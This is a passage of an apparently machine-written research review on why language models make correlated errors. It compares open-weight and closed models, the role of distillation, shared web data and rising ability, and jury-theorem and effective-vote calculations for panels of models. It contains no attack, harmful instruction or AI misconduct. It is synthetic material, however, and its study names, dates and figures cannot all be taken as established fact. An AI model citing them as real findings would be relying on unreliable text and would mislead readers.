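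On a smaller set of 226 descriptions, most kappas were still above 0.8. The main exception was Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, which agreed less with the other models. Its successor, Gemma 4 31B, did not stand out in this way, so the lower agreement was specific to Gemma 3 27B rather than to open-weight models or Google.

This study includes open-weight and closed models from the same developers: gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and the two Gemma models and Gemini 3.6 Flash from Google. That makes it unusually suitable for separating the effect of developer from the effect of release type, but the models agree too much on the main set for either effect to be visible.

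### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Some researchers study an open-weight model to learn about a closed one they can't inspect. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested when this works by comparing eleven models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. For each question, they calculated a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". They used r², the square of the Pearson correlation, to measure how well one model's log-odds predicted another's.

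| Pair | Developer | Release type | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | Same | Both open-weight | 0.956 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o | Different | Mixed | 0.852 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Same | Both closed | 0.838 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B | Same | Both open-weight | 0.795 |

Some pairs of models don't fit a division between open-weight and closed models. GPT-4o's log-odds were slightly closer to those of an open-weight model from Meta than to those of another OpenAI model. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, had low agreement scores with every other model, including the larger Qwens.

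The study's group medians compare models by how the researchers accessed them, not by whether their weights are open. The median r² was 0.650 between "open" models and 0.669 between "open" and "closed" ones. The "open" group contains only five of the eleven models: the four Qwens and the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The six "closed" models include three larger Llamas that the researchers reached through a hosting service. The two groups also differ in size.

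Most of the agreement in log-odds comes from agreement on the answer. The median r² was 0.718 across all questions, 0.498 among questions whose correct answer was yes, and 0.407 among those whose correct answer was no. Among questions that both models answered correctly, it was about 0.2, partly because correlations shrink when the items vary less. A high r² between two capable models may therefore mean mainly that both know the answers.

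Chlenski and colleagues also removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much each model's log-odds changed. The median r² for these changes was 0.451, so models that gave the same answer often relied on different sentences.

In two other results, models did not group by release type. The closed Claude Sonnet 4.6 was close to the open-weight GLM-5 on civil service tasks, and the open models on the Hugging Face leaderboard formed separate clusters.

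### What travels with release type

In the cancer study, release type can't be separated from the developer's country. All five models listed as open-weight come from Chinese developers, and all four closed models come from American ones. If the open-weight models form a cluster, Chinese training data or shared habits among Chinese developers would explain it just as well.

| Study | Open-weight models | Closed models |
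|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 Chinese | 4 American |
| Sun and colleagues | 10 Chinese | 16 American, 1 Chinese |
| van Weesep and colleagues | 4 American | 3 American |
| Chlenski and colleagues | 4 American, 4 Chinese | 3 American |

The laboratory study is the only one of the four in which every model comes from the same country, and its models showed no visible split on the main set. Easy questions could also explain the lack of a split, so it is only weak evidence that country matters. In the study of judges, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 Lite is the only closed Chinese model. If its verdicts were closer to those of the Chinese open-weight judges than the American closed ones, that would suggest that country matters more than release type.

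Accuracy can affect agreement more than any gap these studies report. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the closed judges averaged 86% accuracy and the open-weight judges 80%. Given the published rates, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have a kappa of 0.61 if their mistakes were independent, while the two least accurate open-weight judges, both from the Qwen3-VL line, would have a kappa of 0.30. A researcher who compared closed pairs with open-weight pairs could therefore find a large difference that came from accuracy rather than shared mistakes.

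The judges also differ in leniency. All ten open-weight judges were better at recognising success than at catching failure, and the weakest accepted more than half of the failed attempts. Many closed judges had the same bias, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were stricter than average. An open-weight cluster on this test might therefore reflect shared leniency.

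A model's release date can matter too. In the smaller set of laboratory descriptions, the more carefully checked database labeled 22 as "cell-free". The three oldest models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, identified 68%, 32% and 9% of them. The four newer models, two closed and two open-weight, identified between 84% and 91%. The results divide by age rather than release type, though with so few descriptions this is only suggestive.

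Researchers sometimes run open-weight and closed models with different settings. In the main comparison of judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a high reasoning setting, while the largest Qwen3.5 model and the smallest Qwen3-VL model ran with thinking mode off. Turning thinking on raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points for the small Qwen model and 0.9 for the large one. These gains are modest, but the setting can also change which cases a model gets wrong.

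The software around a model also creates differences. Van Weesep and colleagues ran the open-weight models on their own computers with a tool that restricted them to the permitted labels. They had no equivalent control over Claude, and its response was unreadable for 21 of the 226 descriptions in the smaller set, compared with none for the other models. Counting those responses as disagreements would make Claude look more independent than it is. A provider's hidden filters and instructions can have the same effect.

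Access can even affect which closed models a study includes. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Claude and the GPT-5 family because users can't get log-probabilities from either, so their results for closed models cover only those for which users can see some of the output probabilities.

### A design that could separate the explanations

A regression on pairs of models can estimate the effect of release type while holding other factors constant:

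agreement = b₀ + b₁ × same release type + b₂ × same developer + b₃ × average accuracy + b₄ × accuracy gap + remainder

The first two factors are 1 if the pair matches and 0 if it doesn't. The two models' accuracies are included as their average and the gap between them because the order within a pair is arbitrary. If release type matters in its own right, b₁ should stay above zero after the other terms are included. The researcher could add size, release date and country in the same way if the models vary enough on each.

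A regression cannot separate two factors that always change together. A study with only Chinese open-weight models and American closed ones would give the same b₁ whether the cause was release type or country. The most useful models for separating the two come from developers that release both kinds. Six models, one open-weight and one closed from each of OpenAI (gpt-oss and GPT), Google (Gemma and Gemini) and Alibaba (Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max), would make 15 pairs.

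| Kind of pair | Example | Pairs | If only developer matters | If only release type matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same developer, different release type | Gemma and Gemini | 3 | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
| Different developer, same release type | Gemma and gpt-oss | 6 | Lower agreement | Higher agreement |
| Different developer and release type | Gemma and a closed GPT | 6 | Lower agreement | Lower agreement |

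Suppose the three rows have average excess agreement of 0.20, 0.11 and 0.10. Sharing a developer would then add 0.10 and sharing a release type only 0.01. If the first two figures were swapped, release type would predict agreement better than developer.

Six models are too few to show whether models cluster by release type. The 15 pairs are not independent, because each model appears in five of them, so the usual standard errors would be too small. A researcher could instead shuffle the open-weight and closed labels within each developer, keeping the number of each type the same. With one model of each type per developer, there are only four distinct arrangements, so the true one would show the strongest clustering by chance a quarter of the time. With two of each type per developer, or 12 models in all, there are 108 arrangements.

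The open-weight and closed models should also be close in ability. A small Gemma and the largest Gemini might disagree only because one is much weaker. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini on reasoning tests suggests that these two are a suitable pair. Where no close match exists, subtracting the agreement expected from ability and question difficulty is safer than relying on the linear accuracy terms in the regression.

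All the models should receive the same prompts within a few days, with comparable reasoning settings, the same output rules and no web search. Repeated runs would show how much of the disagreement is noise. The questions also need to be hard enough to produce many shared errors, which the main set of laboratory descriptions is not. Sun and colleagues have a suitable set of 284 difficult attempts, on which the best judge was right 70% of the time and the average judge 52%.

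## Why related and unrelated models make the same errors

Researchers have proposed five main reasons why models share errors. Several can apply at once, but each predicts extra agreement for a different set of model pairs.

| Proposed cause | Pairs that should agree more | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base weights | Versions of one base model, whoever fine-tuned them | These versions agree no more than separately trained models |
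| A developer's own data and methods | Models from one developer, even with separate weights | These models agree no more than models from different developers |
| Training on another model's outputs | A student and its teacher, and students of the same teacher | Students are no closer to their teacher than to other models of similar ability |
| Overlapping web data | All pairs, mainly where common web text is wrong | Models trained on separate text share just as many mistakes |
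| Rising ability | Pairs of strong models | The trend disappears after a correction for question difficulty and faulty answer keys |

Whether models are open-weight or closed affects their agreement only indirectly. Outside developers can fine-tune an open-weight model, so most pairs that share base weights but come from different developers are open-weight.

### Company, architecture and accuracy

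Kim and colleagues tested several of these causes with a regression on each of their three datasets. For the two leaderboards, Hugging Face and HELM, the outcome variable was error agreement between two models. It averaged 0.42 on Hugging Face, compared with 0.13 expected by chance, and 0.60 on HELM, compared with 0.33. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM scored above chance. For the résumé ratings, the outcome variable was the correlation between two models' signed errors.

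| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Unrelated pair of average accuracy | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not tested | not tested |
| First model's accuracy | +0.014 | +0.055 | +0.015 |
| Second model's accuracy | +0.013 | +0.054 | +0.028 |
| The two accuracies multiplied | +0.023 | +0.026 | +0.043 |
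| Variation explained | 34% | 61% | 42% |

The accuracy rows show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy. On HELM, the regression predicts that two models from different companies will have an error agreement of 0.74 if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 0.52 if both are one standard deviation less accurate. Being from the same company adds only 0.02 to the predicted agreement.

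Sharing a company and an architecture matters more on Hugging Face, where it adds 0.14. The same comparison of accurate and inaccurate pairs gives 0.45 for accurate pairs and 0.39 for inaccurate ones. One reason may be that the Hugging Face models span a narrower range of accuracy, so a standard deviation is a smaller difference in accuracy. Models of similar size also agreed more there, but size itself and model generation had almost no effect.

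On résumés, the effect of coming from the same company had a p-value of 0.09. When Kim and colleagues used the raw ratings instead of the errors, the effect rose to 0.034 and became significant. Models from the same company rate résumés similarly, but there is little evidence that they deviate from the human ratings in the same way.

The published standard errors are too small because they treat overlapping pairs as independent. This matters most for small effects, such as the company effect on HELM.

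None of the eight regressions in the paper's appendix includes a term for whether models are open or closed. The Hugging Face leaderboard lists only open models, so the term would be impossible there. HELM includes both kinds, and Kim and colleagues have published their code and data, so another researcher could add it. Without that term, the HELM results can't show whether two closed models share more errors than their companies and accuracies predict.

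### Shared base weights

Fine-tuning starts from a trained network and usually changes it only a little, so a mistake in the base model can survive in every version made from it. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared the internal activity of five base models with that of their instruction-tuned versions, which developers train further on example requests and replies. On a scale where 1 means two networks represent the same inputs equivalently, matching layers scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on average.

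Instruction tuning changed the models' answers much more than their internal activity. Jeong and colleagues asked ambiguous questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two people did something when the text doesn't say. In Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B, instruction tuning turned more than half of the biased answers into "unknown". Models built from the same weights can therefore answer differently on topics that fine-tuning addresses.

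The architecture effect of 0.076 is probably the best available estimate of the effect of shared base weights, but it is rough. Some models share only a design, as TinyLlama does with Meta's Llama, and such pairs would make the estimate too low.

A few pairs of models agree so closely that they probably have more in common than their design. The clearest case is Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which give nearly identical wrong answers for reasons that remain unexplained.

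Closely related models can also account for much of the apparent structure in a larger group's errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for sets of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what their overall skill would predict. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the answer options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question, and it depended on a single model, Llama-3.2-1B. After correcting for guessing by letter, Ali found only a marginal excess and linked it to two pairs of near-duplicate models and Llama-3.2-1B.

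### A developer's own data and methods

Models with separate weights can still share training documents, data filters and examples of good answers. Goel and colleagues ran a small test that helps separate these influences from shared weights. They compared two Falcon3 models from the same developer, one a transformer, like most language models, and the other built on a different design called Mamba. They also compared both models with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They scored the comparisons using CAPA, which measures agreement beyond what accuracy would predict.

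| Pair | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Among the base versions, the two Falcon models are the most similar pair, as expected if models from the same developer tend to agree. After instruction tuning, the Falcon transformer is more similar to Llama and Mistral than to the other Falcon model. Goel and colleagues suggest that different developers fine-tune on similar instruction data. If so, post-training would contribute to agreement between companies as well as within them.

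They also suggest that architecture matters less than training data and fine-tuning, but their figures are less clear on this point. The Falcon transformer's scores with Llama and Mistral are more than twice the Mamba model's in both columns. Architecture may therefore matter too, though one Mamba model is too few to settle the question.

Another possible explanation for the rise after instruction tuning is that the models simply became more certain, since even identical models get a low CAPA when they are unsure. Recalculating the scores from the chosen answers alone would test this explanation.

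### Family resemblance in one-word answers

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) studied agreement on questions with many acceptable answers. The project began with 44 models in July 2026 and had grown to 105 by October. Parikh asked each model to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as trees or tools, usually eight times per category. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

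These answers can show whether related models share unusual preferences, although they aren't errors. Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models for shared rare answers. A simple test flagged 259 pairs. Some models give the most common answer less often than others, which alone can create matches. A separate test that accounted for this flagged 515 pairs. A final test also accounted for how unusual a model's answers tend to be when it doesn't give the most common one, and it flagged none.

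When Parikh pooled the pairs, the score for shared rare answers was 6.01 points higher within families than between them, compared with 2.66 expected from the models' general habits. For 56 of 93 models, the most similar model was from the same family, compared with about 43 expected. This family resemblance is compatible with the result for individual pairs, because one pair shares too few rare answers for a reliable test, while hundreds of pairs together provide enough. The effect is moderate, since the other 37 models were closest to a model from another family.

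In the census, training after the base stage also separated two closely related models. DeepSeek built v3-0324 and v3.2 from the same base but trained v3.2 further. Their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Part of the difference is that v3.2 varies its answers more: it gave the same answer all eight times in only 7 categories, compared with 35 for v3-0324.

### Training on another model's outputs

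A student model trained on a teacher's answers has no independent check on them, so it may learn the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. Developers often use this method, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. They can also train on a competitor's outputs, which would link models from different companies. An early example is Vicuna, an open-weight model that, according to Goel and colleagues, was trained on text written by another language model.

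In 2026, American developers said this was happening on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Claude is closed, and all three companies have released open-weight models.

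OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), American agencies named six companies in an advisory on September 8, and Anthropic has attributed campaigns to seven laboratories. These disclosures don't measure how much Chinese developers as a whole rely on distillation.

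Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check the account records behind Anthropic's claims. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a separate Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. These describe increasingly sophisticated ways to train Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. Together, these sources make it likely that some open-weight models learned partly from closed models, but they don't show how much this affected the open-weight models' errors.

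If the effect is large, it should weaken any split between open-weight and closed models, because open-weight students would agree more with their closed teachers. Students of the same teacher would also agree more with each other. They could look like an open-weight cluster in a study that left out the teacher, but adding the teacher would show that the cluster also includes a closed model. If open-weight models formed a cluster that included none of their plausible teachers, it would need a different explanation.

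The effect should also vary by task. Anthropic describes campaigns that focused on coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning, so shared mistakes may be more common there than on tests of general knowledge. A researcher could compare models a company released before and after a known campaign. If the later model shared more coding errors with Claude than the earlier one did, but no more with GPT models of similar ability, that would be good evidence of distillation.

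The available comparisons across companies don't isolate distillation this well. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared responses from more than 70 models to 100 open-ended requests, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. Among the 25 models studied in detail, the average similarity for each pair ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with Alibaba's qwen-max. Training on model-written text could produce this pattern, but Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear. Parikh also cites a reanalysis in which 20% to 32% of pairs of truly different answers passed the study's similarity threshold.

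Jeong and colleagues measured social bias in 30 models from four families. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 Instruct had nearly the same bias profile as OpenAI's closed GPT-4, although GPT-4 declined to answer more often. Google's closed Gemini models behaved differently from Gemma: they often refused to answer and had low accuracy. Two developers that both try to remove stereotypes can reach similar results separately, so the match between Gemma and GPT-4 doesn't show that either learned from the other. Jeong and colleagues draw no causal conclusions from comparisons between companies.

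*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) examines a common pattern in how 14 small models internally represent true statements from different categories. The researchers predicted before the test that the pattern came from shared lineage. Meta and Google had distilled several of the models from their own larger ones, but OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama were trained without a teacher model. TinyLlama fitted the pattern fifth best and OLMo-2-1B seventh best, both ahead of the two distilled Llamas and one of the distilled Gemmas. This is evidence against distillation as the source of the pattern, but models can represent truth in similar ways and still make different mistakes.

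### Overlapping web data

Developers train their models on large parts of the public web, which contains many false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes how base models can reproduce such errors and how later training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions. Models whose developers had no contact can therefore share an error because they learned it from the same pages.

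*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) suggests that shared training text may explain why models make the same mistakes about writing systems. Four models from competing companies answered questions about the features of 300 scripts. They differed in which scripts they knew well, but they overestimated and underestimated the same features by similar amounts. A flaw in the reference data would also produce this result, because every model would appear to be wrong in the same direction.

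The questions themselves can also steer models towards the same wrong answer. *ADAGE* (2026) tests 14 models on proverbs in Arabic, Japanese and Amharic. It scores how much their wrong answers agree, from 0.33 if they are spread evenly over three options to 1 if they are all the same. The score was above 0.50 even in Amharic, where the models did little better than guessing. *ADAGE* presents this as evidence of shared weaknesses, but a small number of random answers would seldom spread evenly. If the score is the share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option, ten wrong models choosing at random among the three would average about 0.49, so the Amharic result may be close to chance.

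Shared web data doesn't produce shared errors on every task. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examines four models' English translations of texts in Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Among passages with at least one major error, 132 had a major error from only one model, 17 from two, and 1 from three. These counts could understate the overlap, because the reviewers judged only translations with a high "drift" score and so would have missed errors in less unusual translations of the same passages.

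One simple version of the web-data explanation is that models repeat whatever word is most common in text. Parikh's census allows a more direct test of this. The models' top answer, the one they gave most often, was also the answer most common in written text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in written text, but it made up 4 of 828 answers for vegetables. On average, the top answer made up 63% of answers, compared with the 12% expected if models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency.

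Parikh then looked at open models whose developers had released versions from several stages of training. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 3.1 32B on general text, fine-tuned it on example replies, and then adjusted it in two more stages.

| Stage of OLMo 3.1 32B | Answers that match the 105 models' favourite |
|---|---|
| Base model | 23% |
| After fine-tuning on example replies | 54% |
| After training on preferences between replies | 58% |
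| After reinforcement learning | 57% |

Part of the jump after fine-tuning comes from the model learning to answer the question. To separate this from the model's preferences, Parikh compared the probabilities that base models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the eventual favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Training on general text seems to have created much of the preference, and fine-tuning then made the model act on it more consistently.

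Fine-tuning can also introduce an answer. The OLMo base model never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but the fine-tuned version picked it in 27 of 198. The word appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of these examples included a synthetic tool for generating random words, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Developers that train on similar synthetic examples could produce models that favor the same words, even if they collect different web pages.

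### Rising ability

Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average similarity (CAPA) to the others in its group. They excluded pairs from the same developer so that related fine-tuned models couldn't create the trend. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests, and more steeply for instruction-tuned models than for base models. Kim and colleagues' regressions show a trend in the same direction.

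Stronger models may make the same errors because they learn more of the same facts and methods, which leaves them with the same gaps. Another possible reason, which Kim and colleagues raise, is that some wrong answers are closer to being right and more accurate models tend to choose them. If two models both know enough to rule out the same one of three wrong options, random guesses between the other two wrong options match half the time instead of a third.

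Models can also miss the same questions even if their mistakes are unconnected. As models improve, they stop missing ordinary questions, so a larger share of their errors falls on questions that are hard or flawed. Suppose a test has 900 ordinary questions and 100 very hard ones, and any two models err independently of each other within each group.

| | Two weak models | Two strong models |
|---|---|---|
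| Accuracy on ordinary questions | 50% | 95% |
| Accuracy on very hard questions | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in common | 306 | 83 |
| Errors in common expected from overall accuracy | 292 | 18 |
| Error consistency | 0.06 | 0.56 |

The strong models look far more alike than the other pair, although the only link between the models in either pair is the difficulty of the questions. CAPA has a similar weakness because its baseline also uses only overall accuracy.

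Goel and colleagues tested whether question difficulty explains why similarity rises with ability. They grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly and found nearly the same average similarity in every group, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend. Their result shows that the hardest questions are not the only source of similarity. But each average combines weak and strong models, so it doesn't show whether similarity still rises with ability among questions of equal difficulty. Plotting similarity against ability within each group would test this more fully. When Jo and colleagues included difficulty in their baseline, excess agreement on the same kind of data fell sharply.

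Error agreement, the measure that Kim and colleagues used, avoids part of this problem because it counts only questions that both models missed, but it is still sensitive to faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong on 2% of four-option questions, error agreement between two independent models with 95% accuracy rises from 33% to about 87%, while agreement between two with 40% accuracy barely changes. Faulty keys alone could therefore make error agreement rise with ability, although nobody has measured how much they contribute to the trend on HELM.

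The résumé ratings have a related problem. Kim and colleagues subtract the same human rating from both models' scores, so any oddity in that rating becomes part of both errors. Suppose the models' own errors are unrelated. Then

error correlation = variance of the human rater's error / (variance of the human rater's error + variance of each model's own error)

If the rater's error has a variance of 1 and each model's own error has a variance of 2, the correlation between two models' measured errors is 0.33. If better models reduce their own error variance to 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.67. The models' own errors are no more alike than before, but the rater's error makes up a larger share of the total.

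In the census, answers became more conventional across releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen. Claude's did too until its fifth generation, when several models became less conventional. After Parikh separated small models from flagship ones, the overall link between newer releases and more conventional answers was no longer statistically significant. A developer's choices can apparently offset any tendency for more capable models to answer conventionally, at least on questions with many acceptable answers.

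### Shared caution about the future

Models may also agree because they respond in the same way to questions they lack the information to answer. Li and colleagues asked four Claude models and two Qwen2.5 models to estimate the probability of each of 3,000 events from the prediction market Polymarket, without access to other information. They calculated the correlation between models' squared errors separately for events settled by the end of 2024 and events settled after June 2025.

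| Pairs | Earlier events | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Claude and Qwen | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Two Qwen models | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Li and colleagues describe the periods as before and after Claude's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. They attribute the rise to shared hedging, in which models that lack the answer all give estimates close to the usual frequency of such events.

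Hedging can raise this correlation even when the forecasts are independent. Suppose 30% of events happen, and two forecasters each toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 25% and 35%. Their squared errors correlate at 0.94, because their errors depend mostly on the outcome, which is the same for both. If they choose between 10% and 50% instead, the correlation is only 0.50. More cautious forecasts could therefore produce a rise like the one in the table without any new shared mistakes.

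Another result supports the hedging explanation. For later events, Claude Opus's forecasts were worse at distinguishing those that happened from those that didn't, but its stated probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies. More cautious forecasts would produce both changes.

The role of the cutoff itself is less clear. All four Claude models had slightly better Brier scores on the later events, so there is little sign that remembering the earlier outcomes helped them much, though the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. The periods also don't match every model's cutoff. About 480 of the 1,152 later events in the comparison were settled before the January 2026 cutoff listed for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both periods fall after Qwen's October 2023 cutoff, so the small rise between the Qwen models suggests that the change in questions explains only part of the larger rise for Claude,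 but this is a single pair.

The gap between Claude pairs and mixed pairs was nearly the same for earlier events (0.21) and later ones (0.22). The gap could reflect Anthropic's data and methods, but the Qwen models are also older, less accurate and open-weight, so the study can't separate the effect of developer from the effects of ability and release type.

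## How many independent opinions a group of models gives

Suppose two models each get 80% of yes/no questions right, and they give the same answer to a new question. How strongly their agreement suggests that the answer is correct depends on how often they err on the same questions. The error correlation below is the phi coefficient, calculated from whether each model got each question right or wrong.

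| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Odds that a matching answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64% | 4% | 16 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 6 to 1 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 |

A user who asked only one model would have odds of 4 to 1. For any two equally accurate models,

odds after a match = (p / q) × (p + r × q) / (q + r × p)

Here p is each model's accuracy, q is its error rate and r is the error correlation. The first fraction is the odds that an answer is right, given one model alone. The second is how often model B is right when A is right, divided by how often B is wrong when A is wrong. If each model is 80% accurate and r is 0.5, those rates are 90% and 60%, so a match multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If the errors are independent, the rates are 80% and 20%, and a match multiplies the odds by 4.

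Correlated models also match more often, on 84% of questions instead of 68%. The user sees more agreement, but each match is weaker evidence.

A match is stronger evidence that the answer is right when a question has several wrong options. Suppose the two models with a correlation of 0.5 choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both miss, which is the average Kim and colleagues found on HELM. They then give the same wrong answer on 7.2% of all questions, and the odds that a shared answer is right rise to 10 to 1.

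### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, Condorcet showed how a group can be more reliable than its members. His jury theorem assumes that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that they make errors independently. Under these assumptions, the majority vote of an odd-numbered group becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching 100%. If each voter is 80% accurate, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three voters, 94.2% with five and 98.0% with nine.

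Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the independence premise requires the truth itself to be the latest common cause of the votes. Jurors in a trial all hear the same evidence, and if it is misleading, adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely. The wording of a question and overlapping training text can mislead a panel of models in the same way.

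Voters can also be independent in one sense but not another. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independence and show that which one applies depends on factors such as shared evidence. For example, models whose errors correlate only through question difficulty are independent on any one question but not across a test. Adding such models makes the majority more reliable on questions that each model is more likely to get right than wrong, and less reliable on questions that each is more likely to get wrong.

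The way a vote splits is evidence too. For independent, equally accurate voters and two equally plausible answers,

odds that the majority is right = (p / q)^margin

where the margin is the majority's lead in votes. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the example of 14 advisers who are each 70% accurate. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 vote. With nine models that are each 80% accurate, a 5–4 vote gives odds of 4 to 1, no better than asking one model, while a 9–0 vote gives odds of more than 260,000 to 1.

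Those nine models would be unanimous on only 13% of questions. Even if 20 independent advisers were each 90% accurate, at least two would dissent about 61% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortage of such splits a "dissent deficit". After accounting for easy questions and unequal accuracy, researchers can treat this deficit as evidence that the models are not independent.

### The effective number of votes

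The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters whose average would be as steady as the panel's. Let v be the variance of one model's right/wrong marks, and r the mean error correlation between pairs. The sum of k models' marks includes k variances of v and k × (k − 1) covariances of r × v. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average of n independent models would have a variance of v / n. Setting the two equal gives

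n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Two models with an error correlation of 0.5 count as 1.33 independent votes, and nine count as 1.8. As the number of models k grows, the number of independent votes n approaches 1/r, where r is the mean correlation, so a panel with a mean correlation of 0.5 can never count as more than two. Spiro's figure of 1.3 independent forecasters comes from the same formula.

The effective number of votes does not determine how accurate a majority vote will be. Suppose panels X and Y each have three models that answer 100 yes/no questions. Every model gets 80 right, and every pair within a panel has eight errors in common, which makes the error correlation 0.25. Each panel therefore has two effective votes.

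| | Panel X | Panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| All three models wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Two wrong | 0 | 24 |
| One wrong | 36 | 12 |
| None wrong | 56 | 64 |
| Majority right | 92 | 76 |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 56 of 64 | 64 of 64 |

Panel X's majority answer is far more accurate than its individual members, while panel Y's is less accurate than any of its own members. However, unanimous answers are always right in panel Y but not in panel X.

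Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often three or more models are all wrong. In one test, 67 models tried 330 open-ended mathematics problems, and 17 of the problems (5.2%) were missed by every model. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that every model would miss only 2.1%. Seventeen is a small number, and some of those problems may have faulty answer keys, but Chen found a similar excess on programming problems.

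Question format also affects how many errors models appear to share. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, there were 10 questions that no model got right. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests may hide some shared gaps in knowledge.

### Two clusters of models

Suppose the error correlation is 0.5 between models in the same cluster and 0.3 between models in different clusters.

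| Panel | Mean correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Two models from one cluster | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| One model from each of two clusters | 0.30 | 1.54 |
| Six models from one cluster | 0.50 | 1.71 |
| Three models from each of two clusters | 0.38 | 2.07 |
| One model from each of six clusters | 0.30 | 2.40 |

The panel with three models from each cluster has 15 pairs. Six pairs are within a cluster and nine are across clusters, so the mean correlation is (6 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.3) / 15, or 0.38.

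If a panel has k models divided equally among C clusters, the formula becomes

1 / n = across + (within − across) / C + (1 − within) / k

Adding models to the existing clusters shrinks only the last term, while adding clusters also shrinks the middle term. Neither changes the correlation across clusters, so that correlation limits the number of votes. Two clusters provide at most 2.5 votes, however many models they contain, and any number of clusters provides at most 1 / 0.3, or about 3.33.

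If open-weight and closed models were two such clusters, replacing three of six closed models with open-weight ones would add about a third of an independent vote. If the correlation across clusters were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the same replacement would add almost a full vote, for a total of 2.61.

### Nine judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

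| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
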